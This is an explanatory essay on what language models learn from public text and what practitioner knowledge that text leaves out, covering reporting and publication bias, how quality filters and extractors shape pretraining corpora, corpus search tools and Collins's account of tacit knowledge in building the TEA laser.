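# What AI models learn from public text, and what practitioners know that it leaves out

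## How a model learns a field from text, and what text leaves out

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude run on these models, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a physician or a financial analyst. Most of a model's information about medicine or finance comes from text that people wrote and made available to others. Practitioner knowledge, meaning what the people who do a job know and act on, is only partly available in public text. Some of it is in textbooks, but some is in company files, and some is known only to people with long experience who have never written it down.

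### From predicting words to knowing things

A model's education starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives the size of the text as more than ten trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point in the corpus the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which really did come next would have had a higher probability. *PretrainRL* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which is to make this quantity as small as possible over the whole corpus:

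loss = − Σ log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. It falls as the model's probabilities get closer to the patterns in the corpus, but for many sentences, matching those patterns requires knowledge. For example, a case note might say that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, the heart tracing is abnormal, and the team is therefore giving intravenous calcium. A model can give "calcium" a high probability there only if its parameters hold some information about how doctors treat the condition.

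In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this process on a small scale. They invented people, gave each one a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and trained a small model on biographies built from sentence templates. To distinguish knowledge from rote memory, they tested the model on phrasings of each person's biography that it had never seen. The model first learned overall statistics, such as how common each employer was. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible using those statistics alone, without knowing anything about any individual. It began to link facts to the right names only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people.

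Texts in a professional field repeat the typical cases, but few mention the particulars. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains that the expected training signal from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. For a rare fact, a model can often achieve a lower loss by predicting something generic. The survey's example is a model guessing that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The professional equivalent is answering a question about an untypical case as if it were the typical case in the literature.

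Pretraining alone produces a program that continues documents. Post-training then uses expert examples, ratings and practice tasks to turn it into one that answers questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, went through "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Expert examples show the model what a good answer looks like, and ratings push it towards answers that people prefer. With practice tasks, such as writing a program to pass a set of tests, training can reward any program that passes, even if nobody has ever described how to write it.

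Post-training is a less dependable way to add facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model further on new individuals, it quickly lost facts about the old ones. Their model had 44 million parameters, so the result may not fully apply to much larger ones. Post-training also affects what a model does when it does not know an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces confident false answers partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. Badhe and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, in which penalties for error teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or give a bland answer. A user can tell little from either behaviour about whether the corpus contained the fact.

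### Three gaps

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens, a mismatch called reporting bias. For *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme searched about a trillion words of web text and found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". They attribute this to writers leaving out what readers can be expected to know and dwelling on what readers find interesting. News has the same bias. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism took up more than half of the coverage. A base rate is how common something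 is in the relevant population, before considering the details of a case. Anyone who estimated the base rates for causes of death from those articles would get them badly wrong, but could correct them with the public death counts.

People also write favourably about their own work. Positive results are published more often than negative ones (publication bias), and wording can make a result look better than its data support (spin). *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) roughly estimates that if about 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear as successes and about 36% survive replication, the literature overstates success by 56 percentage points. This figure indicates only the order of magnitude, because the 92% is an assumption and one failed replication does not prove a hypothesis false. General statistics about the subject cannot correct these distortions. Correcting them requires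 a list of attempts, recorded before their outcomes were known, or a new round of attempts.

Some knowledge never becomes public. Proprietary knowledge is recorded but stays inside an organisation, patients' files are private, and many routine decisions leave no record. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. According to Anthropic's summary, the company's web crawler respects paywalls and password protection. The company also buys or licenses some private datasets and uses physical texts it has acquired, so the corpus is wider than the open web, but it includes a hospital's case files or a manufacturer's test results only if someone supplies them. To teach a model this kind of knowledge, somebody has to hand over the documents, pay experts for what they know, or let the model learn by practice.

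The last two gaps overlap when projects fail. A failed project that nobody wrote up is absent from the text, but failures in general are only under-reported, because some are written up. A careful reader can therefore correct the estimated failure rate and still never learn why that particular project failed, which is often what the next engineer needs to know.

### A simple model of the distortion

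Let p(x) be how often x happens, and let w(x) be the chance that x gets written up and kept. "Kept" matters because developers run quality filters, programs that score documents and decide which of them stay in the corpus. Then

share of x in text = p(x)·w(x) / Σ p(y)·w(y)

where the sum runs over all the cases, including x.

Suppose a method succeeds half the time, and its users publish 90% of their successes and 30% of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 500 successes yield 450 reports and the 500 failures yield 150. Someone who reads all 600 reports sees a success rate of 75%, even if every report is accurate.

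The odds in the text are the real odds multiplied by the ratio of the two values of w. Here that is 1:1 multiplied by 3, which gives 3:1, or 75%. Halving both publication rates would leave the ratio, and so the 75%, unchanged. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) derives the same property in a much more general setting.

Real values of p and w are hard to find because unpublished work is difficult to count. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits avoided this problem by using a programme that peer-reviews proposals for survey experiments and then runs the accepted ones, which gave them a full list of 221 studies, published or not. Putting their approximate figures into the formula gives the last column below.

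| Result of the study | Share of all studies (p) | Share published (w) | Implied share of published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support for the hypotheses | 41% | 60% | 52% |
| Mixed | 37% | 50% | 39% |
| Null | 22% | 20% | 9% |

The 9% agrees with a direct count by Franco and colleagues, who found that null results made up less than 10% of the published articles. Most of the missing null results never reached a journal, because the researchers who ran the studies didn't write up 65% of their null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result was not significantly related to publication.

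One can also run the formula backwards to estimate w. Gordon and Van Durme set phrase counts beside American accident figures for 2006, which show 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. That is under three mentions for each motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 for each plane crash, so a plane crash carried some 2,700 times the weight. (The text is not confined to one country or one year, so only the scale of the ratio means anything.)

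The model has two limits. First, it includes whether a case appears in text but not how the case is described, so a failure that its author presents as a partial success is counted in the wrong category. Second, when w is zero, the case drops out of the sum, however common it is in practice, and reweighting the text cannot recover it.

### Why more of the same text does not help

In the invented example, a reader sees a success rate of 75% with either 600 reports or 600 million, if publication habits are the same. The larger sample gives the reader more reason to feel sure of that rate because it reduces random error, but it doesn't change w.

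Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this on models that learn from captioned images. People who caption a photograph rarely mention what is to the left of what, or what is absent. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion web captions in the LAION collection use a spatial relation that is visible in the image. They compared 32 versions of one model family, trained on different amounts of this data. Larger models and more data did not improve spatial reasoning or judgments about before and after, and barely improved the handling of negation. They did improve counting, which appears more often in captions. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out much the same things.

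That is good evidence about one older family of models, but the leading closed models tested did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored about 97% on the spatial and the before-and-after questions, though only 65% on negation. The makers of these models do not disclose their training data, so the improvement could come from scale or from better data. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, that very large text-only models overcame some reporting bias about the typical colours of objects, where smaller models amplified it. So size can help. A larger corpus is more likely to contain the rare sentence that states the fact correctly, and a larger model is better able to use it.

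A sentence that states the success rate is one of two things that can correct the skew. If a registry reports that 500 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a reader can learn more about the success rate from that one document than from all 600 case reports. But in training it is still only one document among 601, so an experiment is needed to find out whether a model answers with the stated rate or the one the case reports imply. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes one that would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for the probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. The trials would have to finish after the models' training data ends, or the data may include the results.

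The other way to correct for this is to reason about who writes and why. Someone who sees 75% successes, and knows that successes are three times as likely to be published, can divide each share by its relative publication rate and recover the even split. Andrews and Kasy do this formally. If publication didn't depend on results, original studies and their replications would differ only by chance, in either direction, so they use systematic differences between the two to estimate publication probabilities. In experimental economics and psychology, they estimate that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. A language model trained on text about publication bias could make a rougher version of this correction, but only if it has some estimate of how much more likely successes are to be published in the field at hand, and only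 if it attempts the correction at all.

### Can a model recover what nobody wrote down?

People disagree about how much of the missing knowledge a text-trained model can acquire. The sceptical view goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, apply this to language models, which depend on people's ability to put what they know into words. Their examples of skills that are hard to put into words include crocheting and detecting sarcasm. The sarcasm example seems weak, since people write a great deal of sarcasm and a model can learn from instances without anybody stating the rule. Crocheting is a better example, because text records the pattern but little about the tension of the yarn in the fingers.

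The optimists reply that unstated knowledge leaves traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually does. They warn that these traces are also skewed, since text still mentions planes "that crashed" more often than planes "that landed". Decisions are another kind of trace. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn from experts' decisions and explain the tacit knowledge behind them in a form that helps novices. This partly answers Polanyi, but it works only if somebody recorded the decisions and will share them.

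Paying people to say what they would normally leave out also works, at least for simple things. Kamath and colleagues asked paid annotators to caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With a standard dataset's instructions, 2 captions in 100 used a negation and 2 described a before or after. When the instructions explicitly asked for these, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Models gain skill from such information more slowly. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model further on data rich in counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

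A model that practices a task could in principle learn things that experts can't put into words, because it learns from whether its attempts worked. This requires quick, reliable feedback. Software tests give feedback in seconds, but a mistake in a building's foundation may not show for years.

Much of this dispute depends on why a given piece of knowledge is missing from public text. The optimists have the better case when people left it out because it was obvious, or when an expert cannot explain a decision but the decisions are on record. Access to proprietary knowledge requires permission, however well a model reads public text. The sceptics have their strongest case with skills that leave no record and where it is hard to tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded.

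## Measuring what kinds of writing went into a model

Text reaches a model only if someone publishes it and a developer keeps it. The second step is easier to measure, because several research groups release their corpora and describe how they selected the text. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that does not record what kind of writing each page contains.

### Sorting web pages by topic and format

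Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, which assigns every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, or kinds of document. A report of a drug trial comes under Health and Academic Writing, while a shop's description of a blood-pressure monitor comes under Health and Product Page.

The researchers drafted their categories from existing web directories and had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label sample pages. Where the model's choice between categories was uncertain, they reworded or merged the categories. For example, they combined comment sections and discussion forums into a single format. Labelling a whole corpus with so large a model would be extremely expensive, so they trained a classifier of 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels. They trained it first on a million labels from a cheaper model, then on 80,000 from the large one.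 They then ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text.

On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of its own label, the classifier gave the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time, though agreement fell to about 80% for the format where they agreed least. These figures measure agreement with another model on the clearer pages, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between categories means little.

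The table below gives some of the results. The first column shows the text before any quality filter. Simple rules had already removed obvious junk from this text, and another program had removed duplicates, which together cut the pool from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The next two columns show the roughly 30 billion tokens that each of two quality filters scored highest. The FineWeb-Edu filter imitates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter scores how closely a page resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The last column shows the mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would do best on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

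| Share of tokens (%) | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Predicted best for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formats** | | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 26.4 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
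| Organisations' own news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| **Topics** | | | | |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 26.3 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Before quality filtering, the corpus has 0.23 tokens of academic writing for every token of product page. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raises this ratio about tenfold, to 2.4, and DCLM raises it about sevenfold. If FineWeb-Edu keeps 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, roughly 54% of the academic writing and 5% of the product pages survive. This survival rate is the part of w, in the previous section's formula, that the developer controls. Academic writing's share of the corpus more than triples, even though the filter discards nearly half of it.

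The choice of filter greatly affects how much text about some professions is kept. The Industrial topic, which covers manufacturing, construction, mining, agriculture and utilities, grows by about 40% under FineWeb-Edu and shrinks by half under DCLM. Finance and business loses half its share under FineWeb-Edu but only a fifth under DCLM. Comment sections and forums, where people in a trade sometimes compare notes, take up nearly three times as much of the DCLM selection as of the FineWeb-Edu one. The labels cannot show how much of that text is about work, such as electricians discussing wiring, and how much is about other subjects, such as football.

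### Why the filters select these pages

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. That prediction is a stand-in for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A developer who tries several filters and keeps the one that gives the best scores will therefore end up with text that helps with whatever the benchmarks test.

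Wettig and colleagues measured which kinds of text help a model do well on a test. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mixture of topics, and did the same for formats. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict how well any mixture would do on a given test, and used it to search for the best mixture. For MMLU, the search raised academic writing to 6.2 times its original share and science and technology to 6.4 times. They capped increases at 6.5 times to avoid running out of text, so the best mixture without the cap might contain even more of both.

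The best mixture is very different for HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. That mixture has less academic writing than the original corpus and more than five times as many tutorials. FineWeb-Edu shows the same trade-off. In models of about 1.4 billion parameters, it raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%.

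The researchers measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mixture by copying the filter's shares of topics and formats but picking pages within each category at random. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement across nine tests, but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu therefore works largely by choosing more of certain kinds of document, while most of DCLM's effect comes from choosing between pages of the same kind. A table of topics and formats cannot show which pages DCLM prefers within a category. The researchers also warn that they do not know how well the predicted mixtures carry over to larger models.

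### Whose writing gets through

Earlier filters used a different standard for good text. GPT-3's developers trained theirs to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about the president and elections scored about 35 percentage points above those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not match ratings of how factual news sources are.

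*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested how filters for training data treat web pages by people in different occupations. The study collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, extracted the occupations that individual owners gave for themselves, and ran ten filters over a sample page from each site. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a copy of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. When set to keep only the top 10%, it kept 38% of pages by news correspondents and 34% of those by historians. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of pages by dental assistants. Across the filters that score text by its resemblance to a reference collection, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

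Lucy and colleagues also looked at pages that used more of the vocabulary specific to their owner's occupation. These pages usually scored even higher in occupations that a filter already scored highly, but in the lowest-scoring occupations the extra vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score. Using trade terms therefore doesn't help a home inspector's page get past such a filter, and may make it less likely to. As a result, practitioner knowledge can fail to reach a model even when it has been published.

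These results do not transfer directly to newer filters. GPT-3-style filters scored news sites highly, partly because mainstream news dominates the pages that Reddit users share. The newer FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both reduce the share of news articles. Nobody appears to have repeated the occupational study on them, so it is unclear how they treat writing by home inspectors.

### Over-represented relative to what?

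A common complaint is that models read too much academic, journalistic and promotional writing. Compared with the cleaned web, the complaint is right about academic writing, which takes up 3.6 times its original share after FineWeb-Edu and 1.8 times after DCLM. It is wrong about promotion. Product pages, organisations' own news, organisations' "about" pages, and spam and advertisements together make up 18.8% of the text before quality filtering, 8.6% after FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% after DCLM. (The formats describe the kind of document and not its tone, so a consultant's blog that exists to win clients counts as a personal blog.)

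Both filters reduce the share of news articles but increase the share of essays and other nonfiction, a format that includes journalism such as editorials and magazine features alongside memoirs and obituaries. The combined share of the two formats rises from 15.6% to 20.4% under FineWeb-Edu but falls to 14.9% under DCLM. The share of news also varies by language. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), news makes up 30–40% of the texts in Croatian and Slovenian web corpora, and more than 70% of those in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin. That study used different categories and counted texts instead of tokens, but the gap from the 9% in English is too large for these differences to explain fully.

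All three kinds are almost certainly over-represented compared with everything that people write at work. Unlike papers and press releases, most emails, inspection reports and test logs never leave the organisation, and nobody has counted them, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. There is only slight evidence of it in the corpus, where about 0.9% of the tokens are on pages that WebOrganizer classes as incomplete, which includes pages cut off by a paywall or a login screen.

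### What developers add to the web text

WebOrganizer measures web pages, but developers add other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists all the sources in the model's main pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, scientific papers from the arXiv archive 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. The PDFs and arXiv papers together make up over 14% of the corpus, more than five times the share of academic writing in the cleaned web text, not counting any academic writing among the web pages. The developers sought these documents out by starting their crawler on academic sites and paper repositories. Much of the academic writing that goes into a model like this therefore comes from deliberate choices about what to collect.

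They also tuned the web portion, with a method much like Wettig and colleagues', and the resulting mixture contains far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. They also repeated the best-scoring pages. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and include the top 5% seven times. A topic's share of the mixture can therefore include many repeats of the same documents.

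Some smaller filtering decisions also affect how much practitioner knowledge the corpus contains. The developers removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which probably excludes many price lists, test results and sets of accounts. They also removed documents containing personal information if that type of document was not meant for the public. For example, they would keep a conference paper that names its author's employer but remove a bank statement with the same details. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means the corpus may lack private records even when they are on the open web.

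After the main stage, Olmo 3 trained on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. Going by the documentation's labels, about 58% of this text is synthetic, meaning that a model or another program generated it. It includes quiz questions made from Reddit posts and reading exercises made from Wikipedia. This stage is less than 2% of the size of the main one, but it makes sorting text by format harder, because a nurses' forum discussion no longer looks like one after a model has turned it into flashcards.

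More recent open projects still use the same filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it from the web, built partly from the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu collections. Its developers kept only the quarter or so of FineWeb-Edu documents with the highest educational scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents its corpus in more detail than most, with token counts for each source in each training phase and a list of sources the developers considered but left out.

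Books and licensed collections are the largest uncertainty. GPT-3's developers trained it partly on books whose source they never identified, and the Olmo 3 corpus contains no general book collection. Anthropic buys or licenses some datasets and uses physical texts. Closed models' training data may therefore include many textbooks, manuals and trade publications that no open corpus contains.

### Losing the tables before the filter runs

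Before a filter can score a web page, a program called an extractor has to separate the text from the menus, advertisements and formatting code around it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same pages and applied the same DCLM filtering to each set of results. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filter did so with more than one extractor. Combining all three sets increased the amount of text by up to 71%, with no loss in performance on standard benchmarks.

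The extractors differ most in how they treat tables. The extractor jusText generally deletes them, while trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of the cells. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which 20% of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about tables. The models scored 1.6% when jusText had extracted the pages, 3.7% with trafilatura and 11.9% with a third extractor, resiliparse. DCLM and Olmo 3 use resiliparse, while FineWeb uses trafilatura and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus uses jusText. A page that practitioners rely on for dosing tables or material specifications could therefore be in a corpus without its numbers.

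### Searching a corpus for a sentence

Researchers use search tools to check whether a corpus contains a particular fact, since this can't be determined from its shares of topics and formats. Elazar and colleagues (2024) built What's In My Big Data, which searches and counts text across web-scale corpora, and used it to study duplicates, toxic language and personal information.

Infini-gram, a search engine for exact phrases, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, it checks the middle of the list, decides which half to search, and repeats. Each step halves what remains, so searching a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. A reader could use this to count how often a trade's shorthand, such as the abbreviations in doctors' notes, appears in the corpus.

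*OLMoTrace* (2025) uses infini-gram to connect a model's answer to the text the model trained on. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the program splits the answer into tokens and, at the start of each word, finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears word for word in the corpus. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and shows the user the source documents. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for example, it matched a phrase giving her date of birth. The search covers text from every stage of training, including post-training.

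A match shows that the words were in the training data but does not prove that the model learned the fact from that document. A failure to find one is even harder to interpret, because the same fact may appear in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this using code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. Each changed name breaks a long match into short fragments that many other documents also contain. Anyone checking whether a corpus covers a piece of working knowledge should therefore try several phrasings, including the ones that people in the trade use among themselves.

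### What outsiders can infer about closed models

None of these search tools works without access to the training data, and the companies behind the leading models do not release theirs. California and the European Union now require companies to disclose summaries of their training data. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's law requires high-level summaries but does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is challenging that law, and the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026.

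Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries leave out the practices and reasoning that shape a dataset. The figures above support this, since two companies could truthfully report using Common Crawl while one had three times as much industrial text as the other because it chose a different filter. It would be more useful for developers to report how their data divides among its main domains, which is credited under a criterion in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining. Reporting those shares before and after filtering would be more useful still.

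Outsiders can investigate a model's training data indirectly. Hayase and colleagues (2024) showed how to estimate the mixture of a private corpus from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer has an ordered list of rules for joining characters, and common strings get joined first, so the order reflects how often each string appeared. This method estimates the mixture of text that developers used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text they trained the model on. Researchers can also use membership inference to try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for such methods based on OLMo 2, whose public corpus lets researchers check the answers.

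The open corpora are a better guide to which way a closed model's training data is skewed than to how far. The model's developers probably draw on much the same web and have the same reason to do well on exam-style tests, so the training data probably has a higher proportion of academic and explanatory text, and a lower proportion of sales material, than the web does. The percentages in the table could be quite wrong for any particular model. They are least informative about fields such as law and engineering, where a developer can license large private collections without saying which ones.

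## Finding which working knowledge is missing, and why

To find out what a profession knows but never publishes, one has to start from the work and trace each decision back to what the person making it relied on. Counting the documents in a corpus can't show this knowledge.

### How to audit a field

An audit takes four steps:

1. List the decisions that matter, either because they come up often or because mistakes are expensive. Each should be specific, such as whether to repair or replace a worn pump.
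2. For each decision, find out what an expert consults. It might be a manual, a database, a colleague or the expert's own memory.
3. Note whether each of these sources is public, private or only in people's heads.
4. Where a source isn't public, find out why. The reason often determines whether anyone could supply the knowledge to a model.

The pump manufacturer's manual is probably public and the plant's repair log is probably private, while the fact that a certain rattle means a failing bearing may be known only to a technician. A model may have been trained on the manual, and the plant could give it the log. It could learn about the rattle only if someone described or recorded the sound and noted what the technician later found. Badhe and colleagues list diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices among the things thinly documented in text, so these are good places to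 look first.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) warned in *The TEA Set* that scientists who are asked where their knowledge came from will describe only the part they can articulate. He cites a physicist's remark that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. To find out what experts consult, it is better to go through their recent decisions with the records open and watch them make a few more. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used a similar approach in *LabBench* to build a test for AI models. They searched private laboratory records for past decisions and collected the evidence available when each one was made.

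Experts may also have reasons to withhold what they know. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) points out that workers may fear losing their jobs to a system trained on their knowledge.

One way to check an audit is to give a competent outsider only the public sources and see where they get stuck. Collins studied a case in which several laboratories got stuck this way.

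### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. The following year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and, later, people at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Because the laser either worked or didn't, it gave him a clear test of whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another.

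Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

The table below applies the audit to four things that a builder needed to know.

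| What a builder needed to know | Who knew it | Why the papers were not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether such a laser could work at all | Anyone who had read a short item in *New Scientist* | They were enough, once two years of official secrecy had ended |
| How precisely to shape the electrodes | Laboratories that had succeeded with rough filing, or with lengths of banister rail | Rival laboratories rarely compared notes |
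| That a property of the transformer mattered | An experienced scientist at the Canadian laboratory | Others thought it insignificant |
| Why an apparently exact copy did not work | Nobody | The group that built it gave up |

One laboratory received equations for the electrode shapes, got the impression that the shapes had to be very exact, and could not make them. Collins estimates that the laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its British rivals.

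Collins does not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. He describes a later, unusually detailed article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that planned to follow it still phoned its authors first to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material as a result.

### Five reasons why knowledge stays out of text

Some knowledge is valuable because competitors don't have it. The LabBench tasks come from real drug-discovery and genomics records, and they work as a test only if models haven't already been trained on them. Gamow Labs, which published the test, withheld the names of the compounds in one example and is looking for partners who want more such tasks. Trading firms guard their methods for a similar reason. The laser builders competed mostly for results and reputation, but they withheld knowledge too. A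 scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article proves you have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

Privacy law keeps other records out of public text or removes details from them. Under one common method for sharing American medical records without patients' permission, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifying information, including any date more exact than a year. Unless someone first converts the dates into intervals, a reader can't tell whether a complication came days or months after a treatment.

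Failures often go unrecorded because nobody gains much by writing them up. The British group that built the apparently exact copy could not explain why it didn't work, and stopped. Collins learned of the failure only because he was interviewing people in the field. Many unsuccessful drug trials and chemistry experiments also go unreported.

People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Collins gives the example of solving an equation, which requires knowing that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, whatever the day of the week. He argues that nobody could write out all such rules, because a list of past uses can't determine what is correct in every new case. Language models still handle *x* well because their training text contains many examples of people using it correctly.

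Finally, some skills resist description. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. He argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues while paying attention to something else, as a cyclist might rely on the tilt of the frame while watching the road. A cue loses the meaning it had as part of the whole when the person concentrates on it alone, so the difficulty is more than a lack of vocabulary. He applied the idea beyond physical skills too, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he counted traditions, inherited practices and prejudgments as tacit knowledge that science depends on.

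### Text that exists but is hard to reach

An audit should keep these five causes separate from cases where the text exists but crawlers' access to it is restricted. The text may be behind a paywall, or the site's owner may have asked crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt. An expert with a subscription can read a paywalled page even if a model was never trained on it.

A paywalled text may still be in a corpus. Collins's laser paper, for example, is on JSTOR, an archive that libraries subscribe to, but a copy with JSTOR's terms on its pages is also on a New York University website. If the corpus is open, anyone can check by searching it for a distinctive sentence from the text. If it is closed, the simplest solution is often to buy access to the text and, where the licence allows, give it to the model. That can be much easier than getting knowledge from an expert.

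### Knowledge nobody has told and knowledge nobody can tell

People who call knowledge tacit may mean that nobody has written it down, or that nobody could. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on by working together:

- Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that someone keeps back, or that a journal has no room to print.
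- Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner focus on different things, so the expert doesn't mention what the learner needs and the learner doesn't know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can grasp by pointing, demonstration or touch, but not from words, diagrams or photographs.
- Unrecognised knowledge covers things that an expert does without realising they matter.
- Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge covers things people do without knowing how, such as forming a correct sentence in their first language.

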